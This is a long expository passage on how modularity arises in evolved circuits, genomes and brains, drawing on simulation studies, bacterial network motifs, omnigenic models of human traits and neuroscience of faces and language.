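Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that modules can evolve without any cost on weights if the goal keeps changing in the right way. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, summarise those experiments. Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. One goal was to compute

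(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. When this goal stayed the same throughout, the population typically evolved compact circuits without modules.

In other runs, Kashtan and Alon alternated between the AND goal and an OR goal every 20 generations. Both goals use the same two XOR outputs and differ only in how they combine them. The circuits that evolved typically had three modules, one for each XOR and a third that combined their outputs. After each switch, mutations that rewired the modules for the new goal spread quickly through the population. The modular circuits were usually less compact than those evolved for the fixed goal, with 11 gates rather than 10 in the published example. Neural networks in the same 2005 study and later simulations of folded RNA molecules gave similar results.

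Kashtan and Alon called this regime modularly varying goals. Under it, populations reached a perfect solution in far fewer generations than they did under a fixed goal. The speedup was larger for harder goals, growing roughly as the 0.7th power of the time the fixed goal took. If one goal takes 100 times as long as another when fixed, its speedup from switching is about 25 times as large. But the changes had to preserve the subgoals. Switching between random goals usually disrupted the search, and it produced no modules.

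Modules do not last in simulations with a fixed goal, even if the programmer starts with a modular design. So many possible mutations add a connection between modules that at least one nearly always raises fitness, and the population soon evolves towards a non-modular design.

### How changing goals lead to modules

The 2009 model is simple enough to follow with a pencil. One output depends on two inputs, through weights a and b:

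output = a × (input 1) + b × (input 2)

The first goal is to output 1 for the inputs (1, 1), which any weights on the line a + b = 1 achieve. The second is to output 1 for the inputs (1, −1), which requires a − b = 1. Fitness falls with the squared error and, much more gently, with a penalty of ε × (a² + b²), where ε is a small number.

With only the first goal, the fittest weights are a = ½ and b = ½. The modular solution, a = 1 and b = 0, gives the same output but incurs twice the penalty. With only the second goal, the fittest weights are a = ½ and b = −½. The modular solution is not the fittest under either goal alone, but it is the only one that satisfies both, because the lines of solutions to the two goals cross only there.

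The geometry also explains why the weights settle faster when the goal switches. Under a fixed goal, they move quickly to the line of correct solutions, then slowly along it, because points on the line differ only in the small penalty. If ε is 0.01, the second stage is about 200 times slower than the first. When the goal switches, the weights move quickly to the other line. Because the two lines are at right angles, the weights arrive close to the crossing point and don't need the slow stage. If the switching stops, they move back towards the mixed solution over a time proportional to 1/ε.

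Unlike the A·B = G example, this system has only one stage, so there are no intermediate channels to rotate. A cost on squares now favours the mixed solution instead of being neutral. A cost on absolute size doesn't favour modules either, since every point between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same total of 1. Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions with this cost. Whether a cost favours modules therefore depends on the system as well as on the form of the cost.

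With three or more inputs, the lines for two random goals almost never meet, so the population moves back and forth between them and does badly at both. If two goals happen to share a solution that isn't modular, switching leads quickly to that solution. Switching therefore drives a population towards whatever the goals have in common, which is a modular design only if the goals share subgoals. The goals also have to switch faster than the crawl, or the population evolves as if each goal were fixed.

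In this much-simplified model, the fitness landscape is a smooth hill, whereas a real one may have many local peaks where a population can get stuck. Kashtan and colleagues expect such peaks to make switching even more useful. The circuit experiments are consistent with that, but the algebra doesn't prove it.

### A cost on connections

Modules make later adaptation easier, but that does not by itself explain why they evolved, because an organism gains nothing now from being easy to modify later. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) looked for a selection pressure that acts immediately. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals, so selection for fewer, shorter connections might be enough to produce modules.

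Their main test used an artificial retina of eight pixels, a task from the research on varying goals. Certain patterns on the left half counted as objects, as did slightly different patterns on the right half. A network saw all 256 possible pictures and had to report for each one whether there was an object on both sides. In 50 runs, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost, though this cost came into play only a quarter of the time. The task never changed. After 25,000 generations the two groups differed sharply:

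| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers (median run) | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a neuron that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |

The networks with a connection cost performed better on the task even though they weren't selected for performance alone. They had fewer connections to adjust, and a mutation in one module was less likely to disrupt the other.

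The researchers then took networks that had mastered the task and changed the question to whether there was an object on *either* side. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, while those that had evolved without one took 65. When the researchers made the opposite change, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

The penalty in these experiments was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. Unlike a penalty on squared weights, it does not depend on how strong a connection is, so replacing one strong connection with several weak ones does not reduce it. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of length, gave similar results. So did shuffling the positions of the inputs, which showed that modules did not appear only because the left pixels lay close together.

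Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including many that were non-modular and had high connection costs, so selection for performance alone did not favour modules. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

The researchers also gave the networks a problem with no separate parts, which was to report whether any four pixels were on. Networks with a connection cost still became more modular than those without one, though less so than on the retina task. A connection cost can therefore produce clusters that correspond to no division in the problem, which makes the modularity score harder to interpret.

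The link between low connection cost and modularity may not hold for every task. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), networks evolved to forecast chaotic patterns, without selection for modularity. Their modularity scores settled into a narrow intermediate band and stayed there as their connection costs then fell steeply. The best forecasters apparently needed a certain amount of modularity.

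### Mutation, specialisation and duplication

Programmers usually mutate a weight by adding a random number to it. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplying it by a random number is closer to biology. Mutations often change the energy with which two molecules bind, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy. If two mutations each halve the strength, together they cut it to about a quarter.

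The difference between additive and multiplicative mutations matters most for weights near zero. Multiplying a tiny weight by 0.5 or 1.5 leaves it tiny, while repeated addition moves it away from zero. In the simplest simulation, two numbers had to add up to 1. Additive mutations spread the population along the whole line of solutions, but multiplicative ones gathered it near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one of the numbers is almost zero.

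Friedlander and colleagues then evolved two-stage systems that had to satisfy A·B = G. When G was modular, multiplicative mutations produced modular A and B, although the goal never changed and selection didn't penalize connections. Systems evolved with additive mutations also met the goal, but their channels were mixed. When G wasn't modular, multiplicative mutations still produced many near-zero weights, but the remaining weights didn't form modules. Selection also had to be fairly lenient, because very strict selection kept the population from exploring widely enough to find the near-zero weights.

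Some of the disorder in simulated evolution may therefore come from a programming convention rather than from natural selection itself. But this convention can't explain the disorder in Robby or Thompson's chip. Robby's genes are actions in a table and the chip's are bits, so neither kind of gene has an adjustable strength that a mutation could multiply.

Another explanation for modularity is that bodies contain specialised parts. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of active and inactive genes. For the next 1,500 generations, it favoured networks that could produce this pattern and a second one from different starting conditions, as cells in two parts of a body might. The two patterns differed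 in the states of five genes and were the same in the other five.

Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, the normalised modularity score rose from −0.1 to 0.7, and the network split into the five genes that stayed constant and the five that changed. Selection removes connections between the two groups because they tend to disturb genes that should stay the same or hold back genes that should change. When all ten genes had to change, modularity did not increase, although the networks still learned both patterns.

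These demands stayed constant for the whole second phase, and the modules were still there 10,000 generations later. The mechanism resembles modularly varying goals, except that the goals vary between parts of the body instead of over time. Something similar may happen in training. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks, whose neurons feed signals back to one another, became more modular when they learned several tasks than when they learned one.

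Modules could also be a by-product of the way genomes grow. When a copying error duplicates a gene, the copy starts out interacting with the same partners as the original. Repeated duplication, followed by random gains and losses of connections, can produce clusters even if the clusters bring no advantage. Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde, among others, have proposed models of this kind. If they are right, some of the modularity in cells can be explained without assuming that it is useful.

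Duplication may also solve a problem that small mutations cannot. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), Tosh tested whether modules evolve simply because they compute better. His networks had 96 inputs, 48 intermediate neurons and one output. In earlier work, networks of that size with a fixed modular layout had outperformed non-modular ones. But modules never evolved when mutations could add or remove individual connections, even when Tosh varied the mutation rates, the task, the network size and the starting connections. The large networks usually ended up with designs that performed worse than the fixed modular layout, probably because every small change to those designs made them worse still.

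Tosh then trained a network with 8 inputs, duplicated it and its weights, gave the copy 8 new inputs, and repeated the process until there were 16 modules. Performance fell for a while after each duplication, then generally rose above its earlier level, though part of the improvement may have come from the extra inputs. The experiment shows that duplication can produce a large modular network even when small changes to connections can't. It doesn't show that duplication creates the modules themselves, since Tosh copied whole modules and added no connections between them.

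### Which forces matter in nature

In the post *Evolution of Modularity*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that modularly varying goals explain why organisms are so much more modular than the products of genetic algorithms. If he is right, biologists should find modules where demands vary independently, and less separation between parts elsewhere. Bacteria have separate components for sensing, processing and movement, and different bacteria have to follow different chemicals and trade off speed against energy differently. Animals have separate guts and lungs, and a new habitat may change what they eat without changing how they need to breathe. The ribosome, which builds proteins, faces much the same demands in every organism, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

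These cases fit, but Wentworth acknowledges having seen no quantitative evidence that natural goals vary in this way. Parter and colleagues found that bacteria from changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. This is some indirect evidence, but an environment can change often without changing modularly. Tosh also points out that modularity in these networks increases with size, so a fair test has to compare networks of similar size.

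A bigger difficulty for the varying-goals explanation is that many modular traits face stable demands. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner give the example of the genes that set the front and back of each segment in a fly embryo, which form a robust module and seem to do similar jobs in a wide range of insects. The demands on a fly's segments seem unlikely to still vary in a modular way, yet in the simulations modules decay once the goals stop changing. The decay might be slow when connections carry little fitness penalty, but it would have to be very slow to preserve a module across so many kinds of insect. Specialisation explains this case better because it maintains modules under constant demands.

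Wentworth has two objections to the idea that connection costs are the main cause of modularity. He argues that if these costs were large enough to shape organisms, connections should use a large share of an organism's resources, but the signalling molecules in a bacterium take few resources to make. He also thinks the costs and benefits would have to be delicately balanced, which he finds implausible for something as widespread as modularity. He makes an exception for the human brain, where connections plausibly do use a large share of resources.

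In response to the first objection, even a small cost can decide between thousands of designs that perform equally well, unless chance outweighs its effect. On the second, the retina results held up when Clune and colleagues substantially changed how often the cost affected selection, so the balance was not delicate in that experiment. However, Béna and Goodman offer some support for Wentworth. They note that two studies in which trained networks became modular by minimising connection costs both needed an additional technique.

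Biologists lack evidence that connection costs matter inside cells. Several studies suggest that nervous systems keep their total wiring short, and there is strong evidence of similar economy in blood vessels. For genes and proteins, Clune and colleagues can only suggest possible costs, such as the limited space near a gene for the molecules that regulate it. A reasonable guess is that connection costs matter more in brains, while specialisation and duplication matter more in cells.

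In the retina experiments, connection costs and varying goals together produced more modularity than either did alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs may act first, because selection for adaptability can favour modularity only once a network is modular enough to adapt faster. Nobody has watched modules evolve in a natural population under controlled conditions, so judgements about the relative importance of each force rest on simulations and comparisons between species. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that trained networks face none of the metabolic pressures that brains do, so they provide another kind of evidence.

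In a later comment on the post, Wentworth draws the much broader conclusion that the world itself has a modular structure and that systems optimised to succeed in it tend to reflect that structure. Trained neural networks should then contain parts that people can recognise, at least if they know the environment the networks learned from. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that blind optimisation yields designs without modules. But the retina task also had a modular structure, with left and right halves that a network could judge separately, and in 50 runs selection for performance alone never put the two halves into separate modules.

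## How far evolved cells and genomes have been understood

Wentworth used to expect organisms to resist human understanding. In *Book Review*, he recalls a talk by a synthetic biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm and asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused, because "it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist thought the same was true of organisms, and that people could list their parts or simulate the whole but had no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

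Wentworth agreed, and thought the same of deep neural networks. He changed his mind over the next few years, partly because of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. Alon argues that evolution tinkers at random but keeps arriving at the same small set of circuits, and that people can understand these circuits.

### Recurring circuits in bacteria

*E. coli* has about 4,500 genes for proteins and about 300 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off. Some transcription factors become active when the cell is starving, others when its DNA is damaged. If we draw an arrow from each transcription factor to every gene it controls, we get a network. Alon looked for network motifs, small patterns of arrows that occur far more often than they would in a random network.

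The known network he analysed had 424 nodes and 519 arrows. Forty transcription factors controlled their own genes, compared with about one in a random network. Another motif was the feed-forward loop, in which X controls Y and both control Z. The network contained 42 of these loops, compared with an average of 1.7 in random networks.

That comparison overstates how unusual the loops are. A few transcription factors control a great many genes, and if one factor controls 100 genes, any arrow between two of them completes a feed-forward loop. In *Feed-forward Loop Network Motif*, a lecture at MIT, Gore therefore also compares the network with scrambled versions of itself, as researchers do for modularity scores. The scrambled networks contain about 7 loops, give or take 5. The real network still has far more, but the excess shrinks from about 31 standard deviations to 7.

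### A circuit that ignores brief signals

In a coherent feed-forward loop, X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two routes either both activate Z or both repress it. *E. coli* uses one to control when it digests the sugar arabinose. It prefers glucose, so making the enzymes for arabinose is worthwhile only when glucose is scarce and arabinose is available. X is a protein called CRP, which becomes active when glucose runs low and a small molecule called cAMP builds up. Y is AraC, which arabinose activates. Z is the set of genes for the enzymes, and these genes need both X and Y to turn on.

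Suppose arabinose is present and cAMP suddenly rises. CRP becomes active almost at once and switches on production of AraC, but the enzyme genes stay off until there is enough AraC. In a simple model that starts with no AraC, its level after t cell generations is

level = maximum × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

If the enzyme genes need AraC at a fifth of its maximum level and the cells divide every hour, the delay is about 19 minutes. A ten-minute pulse of cAMP raises AraC to only 11 per cent of the maximum, so the cell doesn't start making the enzymes. When a longer signal ends, production stops immediately, because the genes need CRP as well as AraC.

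Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested this prediction in living bacteria. They used a fluorescent protein to track the activity of the arabinose genes while adding or removing cAMP. The genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes, which respond to cAMP without a feed-forward loop, but switched off without this delay. In nature, cAMP can rise accidentally for about 20 minutes when the bacterium moves between growth conditions.

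The genes for the bacterium's flagella, the spinning tails it swims with, form a similar loop in which either X or Y is roughly enough. For this loop, the model predicts a delay only in switching off. Experiments found a delay of about an hour, which disappeared when researchers deleted Y. On Woodward's account, a correct what-if prediction like this is good evidence of understanding.

The model describes an average, however. *Single Cell Kinetics of Phenotypic Switching in the Arabinose Utilization System* describes how individual cells switch on their arabinose genes abruptly and at different times after arabinose arrives. The timing varies more when there is less arabinose. The wiring also doesn't fully determine how a circuit behaves. Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, modelled the small molecules that control transcription factors in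 living cells. In their example, these molecules could change a transcription factor's effective binding strength to DNA about a thousandfold. A circuit that could in theory act as a two-way switch may never do so in a cell if switching requires binding strengths outside that range.

### Why reliable circuits may be easier to recognise

Wentworth's main explanation for this legibility is that few designs work reliably in a cell, where the number of each molecule fluctuates. For example, a receptor on the cell's surface may report an outside signal by attaching chemical tags to a messenger protein inside. A cell with 20 per cent more receptors would attach tags 20 per cent faster and overestimate the signal. Some receptors also remove the tags, which looks wasteful. But the number of tagged proteins settles when

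a × R × untagged = r × R × tagged

where R is the number of receptors, and a and r are the rates at which each receptor attaches and removes tags. R cancels out, so the tagged share is a/(a + r) however many receptors the cell has. The signal changes a and r, and the cell can read it correctly without counting its receptors.

Wentworth also mentions a computer search for chemical systems that could reliably lay out an embryo's tissues. Only systems in a few tiny regions of the possible settings worked, and they all used a similar mechanism.

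A bacterial circuit may be easier to explain than Thompson's chip because it has to tolerate more variation. Thompson's circuits had to work on only one chip, and the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved failed on other chips of the same model. A bacterium's descendants all differ in their numbers of molecules, so selection disfavors circuits that depend on exact quantities. But a reliable circuit doesn't necessarily have separable parts. The "emergent" two-gene circuits that Jiménez and colleagues found were as robust as the ones they could divide into parts.

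### The circuits that textbooks leave out

Readers of Wentworth's review objected that a textbook is a biased sample because it covers the mechanisms researchers have managed to explain, so its many legible circuits are little evidence of how many illegible ones there are. Wentworth replied that biology will contain unexplained systems until it is finished, and that a system isn't opaque just because nobody has explained it yet. In his view, the book is a reason to expect most systems to be legible, and the main evidence that a particular one isn't would be failed attempts to understand it.

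He is right that unexplained doesn't mean inexplicable, but this doesn't answer the objection. To estimate how often biological systems can be understood, we need to count the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, and a textbook records mostly successes.

The motif counts are less vulnerable, because they include every known arrow whether or not anyone can explain it. Removing or rearranging a quarter of the arrows at random also leaves an excess of feed-forward loops. But the gaps in the network may not be random, because biologists may miss complicated connections more often than simple ones. The network also shows only direct control of genes. Many of the cell's feedback loops run through interactions between proteins, so the network has almost no feedback loops apart from genes that control themselves.

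A fairer test would use genes or traits that nobody chose for being easy to explain. The smallest working genome biologists have built is one such sample, and when they built it they didn't know the function of about a third of its genes. Studies of human traits provide a much larger sample.

### Thousands of genes for one trait

A genome-wide association study compares many people's DNA at places where people commonly differ, known as SNPs, to find variants associated with a trait such as height. It tests every SNP in the data, whether or not anyone knows what the SNP does.

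A study of height found 697 places in the genome with clear effects, but together they explained only 16 per cent of the variation. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) later estimated, in *An expanded view of complex traits*, that 62 per cent of all common SNPs are associated with some difference in height. Most of these have no effect of their own and are inherited along with one that does, but more than 100,000 probably do affect height. The median SNP is associated with a difference of 0.14 millimetres.

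Diseases showed a similar pattern. Genes for nervous-system functions contributed only modestly more to the inherited risk of schizophrenia than their number would predict. Protein-binding genes contributed the most, simply because they are the largest category.

Boyle and colleagues explain this with the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. The other genes active in the same tissue may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more, and the cell's networks are so densely connected that nearly any of these peripheral genes can slightly alter a core gene's activity. Together, these small effects outweigh the effects of variants in or near the core genes.

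*Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) expresses the omnigenic model as an equation. The equation sums the heritable variation in each core gene's activity and includes a term for every pair of core genes that vary together. About 70 per cent of the heritable variation in a typical gene's activity comes from distant parts of the genome, and the rest comes from DNA near the gene.

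Suppose a trait has 100 core genes with equal effects in the same direction, and each contributes a heritable variance of 1. If the genes vary independently, the total is 100, of which DNA near the genes contributes 30. If shared regulators instead give each of the 4,950 pairs of genes a correlation of only 0.1, the pairs add 2 × 4,950 × 0.1 = 990. This raises the total to 1,090, so DNA near the core genes accounts for less than 3 per cent.

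The model also implies that most genes have many effects, because a variant that alters a tissue's network can slightly influence every trait that depends on that tissue. This looks like the opposite of functional modularity, but *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* (2026) argues that modules in the network keep many of these effects within particular pathways.

Later studies mostly support the model's broad outline. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) reports that peripheral genes commonly act together on core genes in the tissues relevant to a disease, though it doesn't measure the size of the effects. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that even the level of urate in the blood, a much simpler trait than a disease such as diabetes, depends on a huge number of variants. This suggests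 that such diseases don't involve many genes only because they combine several processes. The model's weakest part may be its distinction between core and peripheral genes. Boyle and colleagues allow that the distinction may be a matter of degree, and that some diseases may have no core genes.

Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, studied 5.4 million people and found 12,111 SNPs that account for nearly all the heritability of height due to common SNPs in people of European ancestry. These SNPs lie in segments covering about a fifth of the genome, so the effects on height may be less evenly spread than Boyle and colleagues thought, but that is still far more of the genome than anyone could follow as a mechanism.

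The same SNPs predict about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10 to 20 per cent in other populations. One reason is that many of them are markers for a nearby causal variant, and the correlation between the two differs between populations. Like Woodward's barometer, such a marker can predict an outcome without explaining it.

### Dependencies that bring no benefit

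Some of the interdependence among a cell's parts may serve no purpose. Suppose protein B happens to stick to protein A, which works well alone. A mutation that would have made A unstable is now harmless, because B holds A in shape. If the mutation spreads by chance, A can no longer work without B, although it works no better than before. Many mutations can create such a dependency and few can undo it, so dependencies tend to accumulate. Biologists call this process constructive neutral evolution.

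Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) studied a likely example in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*. A pump in yeast cells contains a ring made of three kinds of protein, whereas the same ring in animals has only two. The researchers reconstructed the ancestor of two of the yeast proteins and found that it could replace both. The ancestral gene had duplicated, and the protein made by each copy had then lost the ability to fit into some positions in the ring, so yeast now needs both proteins.

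A biologist who deletes either gene will find that it is essential, and may look for a special contribution that it doesn't make. This is an exception to Wentworth's lesson that designs which look wasteful often turn out to have a purpose. But the ring isn't hard to understand, since the researchers could say what each protein does and which substitute would work. Neutral dependencies add to what must be described in a system, but they don't necessarily make it hard to understand. Nobody knows how much of the cell's complexity arose this way.

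### Whether biologists could fix a radio

Progress in biology may be slow because cells are tangled, or because biologists use the wrong methods. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik separated these explanations by imagining biologists studying a radio, which people certainly can understand. They would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which ones silenced the music. The resulting long list of essential parts wouldn't help anyone fix a radio whose parts were all present but badly tuned. An engineer could fix it with a circuit diagram that gives each component's value, and Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a similarly precise language.

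If these methods would fail on a radio, their failure on a cell is weak evidence that cells are beyond understanding. The arabinose circuit supports Lazebnik's case, because a simple equation predicts its delay in only one direction, while a list of its three components wouldn't. But he didn't show that cells are like radios. Thompson and Layzell had an engineer's language and tools, and still couldn't explain how a circuit of 32 logic cells measured the length of a pulse.

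### From genes to red blood cells

Better methods have since made some progress in explaining whole traits. Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, tried to explain how genes affect the amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell. They started from an experiment in which other researchers had turned down nearly 10,000 genes in leukaemia cells, one gene per cell, and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. They combined the results with data on the effects of broken genes in more than 450,000 people.

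They judged that working out every causal link between individual genes would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible with current data. They sorted genes that were active together into 60 groups, called programs, and estimated how each gene affected each program and how each program affected the trait. The resulting map has three main processes: haemoglobin production, cell division and autophagy, in which a cell breaks down its own parts. It correctly gave the direction of the effect for 43 of the 59 top genes, compared with about 30 expected by chance. It also explained why damage to one gene, *SUPT5H*, has such a large effect. The gene promotes haemoglobin production and inhibits the other two processes, and all three effects raise the amount of haemoglobin per cell.

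The programs weren't always functional modules. Genes that turn up the program for copying DNA tend to raise haemoglobin per cell, while the genes inside the program tend to lower it. Ota and colleagues think the first group changes how long cells spend copying their DNA, whereas losing a gene from the second damages cell division itself. The traits were also relatively favourable test cases, chosen because the leukaemia cells resemble the precursors of red blood cells. The same data explained little about the number of lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell.

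*Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (2026) describes a method for separating a gene's direct effects on other genes from those that pass through intermediates. The method accurately predicts the effects of unseen combinations of perturbations and recovers the correct connections in linear systems. Recovering them in real cells is harder because many cellular circuits are nonlinear. For example, the arabinose genes turn on only when both of their inputs are present.

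This progress suggests that poor methods were part of the problem, but tracing a whole trait back to its genes remains much harder than explaining a local circuit. Biologists can predict how deleting one regulator will affect the flagella genes, but they can't yet trace the steps by which most of the 12,111 SNPs associated with height influence it. In *Generative prediction of causal gene sets responsible for complex traits*, Kuznets-Speck, Ogonor and colleagues (2025) still call the link between genes and the traits of whole organisms an open question, because the number of possible gene combinations grows explosively.

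## Modularity in brains

Brains evolved under several of the conditions that produce modules in simulations. Their connections take up space and use energy, and seeing, hearing and walking are separate problems whose demands can change independently. But neuroscientists disagree about how far a brain divides into parts with separate functions.

### Three views of the mind's parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception and language depend on modules. Each module handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has little access to what else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor also expected modules to have fixed places in the brain and to break down in characteristic ways.

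Fodor thought reasoning had no modules, because deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows. He blamed the absence of modules for psychologists' lack of progress in explaining reasoning. His view is an early version of the claim that people can understand only what divides into modules.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that reasoning has modules too, a view known as massive modularity. They expected selection to build separate mechanisms for problems as different as choosing a mate and catching cheats. Their best-known evidence is a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people choose correctly when the rule is abstract, but about three quarters do when the task is to catch someone who takes a benefit without earning it. Critics reply that people may simply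 interpret the two kinds of rule differently. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has also defended massive modularity, using Simon's argument that complex systems evolve more easily from semi-independent parts. But selection for performance alone did not produce modules in the retina simulations, so the argument depends on some further pressure, such as a penalty on connections.

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that evolution mostly finds new uses for old circuits. *More Thumbs Than Rules* describes this "massive redeployment" hypothesis as an alternative both to assigning each mental function its own brain region and to treating the brain as an undivided whole. In a 2010 review of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments, Anderson found that a typical large region of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was active in nine of eleven kinds of task, such as vision, language and emotion.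 Regions can also take on new functions. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes an experiment in which sighted people wore blindfolds during five days of intensive braille training. Magnetic stimulation then showed that their "visual" cortex was contributing to touch.

Pan and Li (2022), in *Book review of the adaptable mind*, reason that if brain regions serve so many functions, language and other faculties should not count as modules. That may be right for whole faculties, but a module that does a smaller job can still serve many functions. In Kashtan and Alon's circuits, the same two XOR modules served both the AND goal and the OR goal. Someone who recorded only which parts were active under each goal would have found that the modules served both, but might have missed that each did one simple thing.

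### Faces

Some of the oldest evidence for specialised parts comes from people with brain damage. After a head injury, a man known as C.K. could no longer recognise most objects, but he recognised faces normally. When shown a painting of a face made of vegetables, he saw the face but not the vegetables. After a series of strokes, a farmer known as W.J. could not recognise people he knew, but he learned to tell his sheep apart by their faces. The two cases come close to a double dissociation between human faces and everything else.

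In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to look for a matching region in healthy people. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area on the underside of the brain that responded more strongly to faces than to objects. But later studies found that activity in such areas carries information about things other than faces, so a stronger response to faces does not prove that the area processes only faces.

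Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues tested this in *Facephenes and rainbows* (2017) on a patient who had electrodes on the brain for medical reasons. When they stimulated the face area, the patient saw an illusory face on top of whatever object was in view. Stimulating a nearby site that responded to colour produced illusory rainbows. The object itself looked the same in both cases, whatever information the face area carried about objects.

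Other patients' experiences have been less clear. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes stimulation of 52 sites in this part of the brain, 24 of which responded selectively to faces. Patients looking at a face reported that it became distorted when current was applied to some of these 24 sites, but not when it was applied to any other site or when the stimulation was faked. These were informal bedside tests. In *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, patients rarely noticed stimulation of the face area, and nobody reported seeing a face.

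Stimulating one brain region may also affect others. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity* reports on a single patient in whom stimulating one face-selective region weakened the response to faces in distant regions, including some on the other side of the brain. An illusory face therefore shows that the stimulated site can influence face perception, but other regions may produce much of the effect.

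A stronger response to faces could also arise without any mechanism built for them. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes an artificial network trained to tell images apart without labels. Some of its units came to respond most strongly to faces, others to bodies, scenes or words. On this account, the brain's face area is one part of a general code for telling images apart.

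### Language

Brain damage can also impair language while sparing other kinds of thought. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men whose brain damage had left them unable to distinguish between sentences such as "the man killed the lion" and "the lion killed the man". They could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, and sums with brackets. Their arithmetic evidently didn't depend on the grammar they had lost.

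*The language network as a natural kind* (2026) argues that the areas that process language form a real unit, with shared responses and coordinated activity. Nearby areas for hearing and producing speech are separate and, unlike the language areas, are not sensitive to meaning. Much of this evidence comes from a method that locates the language areas separately in each person. Their position varies between people, so averaging scans across people can mix them with neighbouring areas that respond to any difficult task. *The Extended Language Network* uses this mixing to explain why some studies found the language areas less selective. The same problem could inflate Anderson's counts, because two tasks may activate different small areas within one large region.

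But the language network is more spread out than the traditional picture of a few areas on the left side of the brain. *The Extended Language Network* analysed scans of 772 people and found 17 more areas that respond to language, 10 of them below the cortex. Nobody yet knows what most of them contribute.

Researchers have had less success in dividing the network itself. An obvious division would be between working out how words fit together (syntax) and retrieving their meanings. Researchers can test for this by comparing brain responses to sentences, lists of unrelated words, and nonsense sentences that keep their grammatical endings. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings*, found no part of the network that handled syntax but not word meanings, even in small sets of voxels, the tiny cubes into which a scan divides the brain.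 *Distributed sensitivity to syntax and semantics throughout the language network* reached a similar result with scans of individual people, and describes specialisation within the network as mostly a matter of degree. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity* also found that models of meaning and models of syntax both predicted activity across a wide network, though their relative success varied by region.

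These results don't settle whether the brain separates syntax from meaning. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so every voxel could contain separate neurons for the two. The comparison also assumes that a list of words involves little syntax, but knowing the word "devour" includes knowing that it needs an object. Researchers can ask the same question about artificial language models, where they can measure and switch off every neuron.

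### Groups in the wiring

The evidence from wiring seems to support modularity strongly. *Efficient coding in the economics of human brain connectomics* describes modularity as a common feature of nervous systems across species. The neuroscientists Olaf Sporns and Richard Betzel use the structural definition of a module. *The Altered Reconfiguration Pattern of Brain Modular Architecture Regulates Cognitive Function* gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical range of Q for strongly modular networks.

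A score of 0.3 is a low threshold, however, since even random networks can score higher. *Disrupted Functional Brain Connectivity and Its Association to Structural Connectivity* applied this threshold to the brain networks of healthy people, people with mild memory problems and people with Alzheimer's disease. All three groups met it, but scores tended to fall as the impairment grew worse. The researchers divided the healthy network into seven modules and the Alzheimer's network into five. Comparing the groups is more informative than checking each against the threshold, because the same method produced all the scores. Q also fell as the researchers included more of the weaker links, so scores from studies with different cut-offs aren't comparable.

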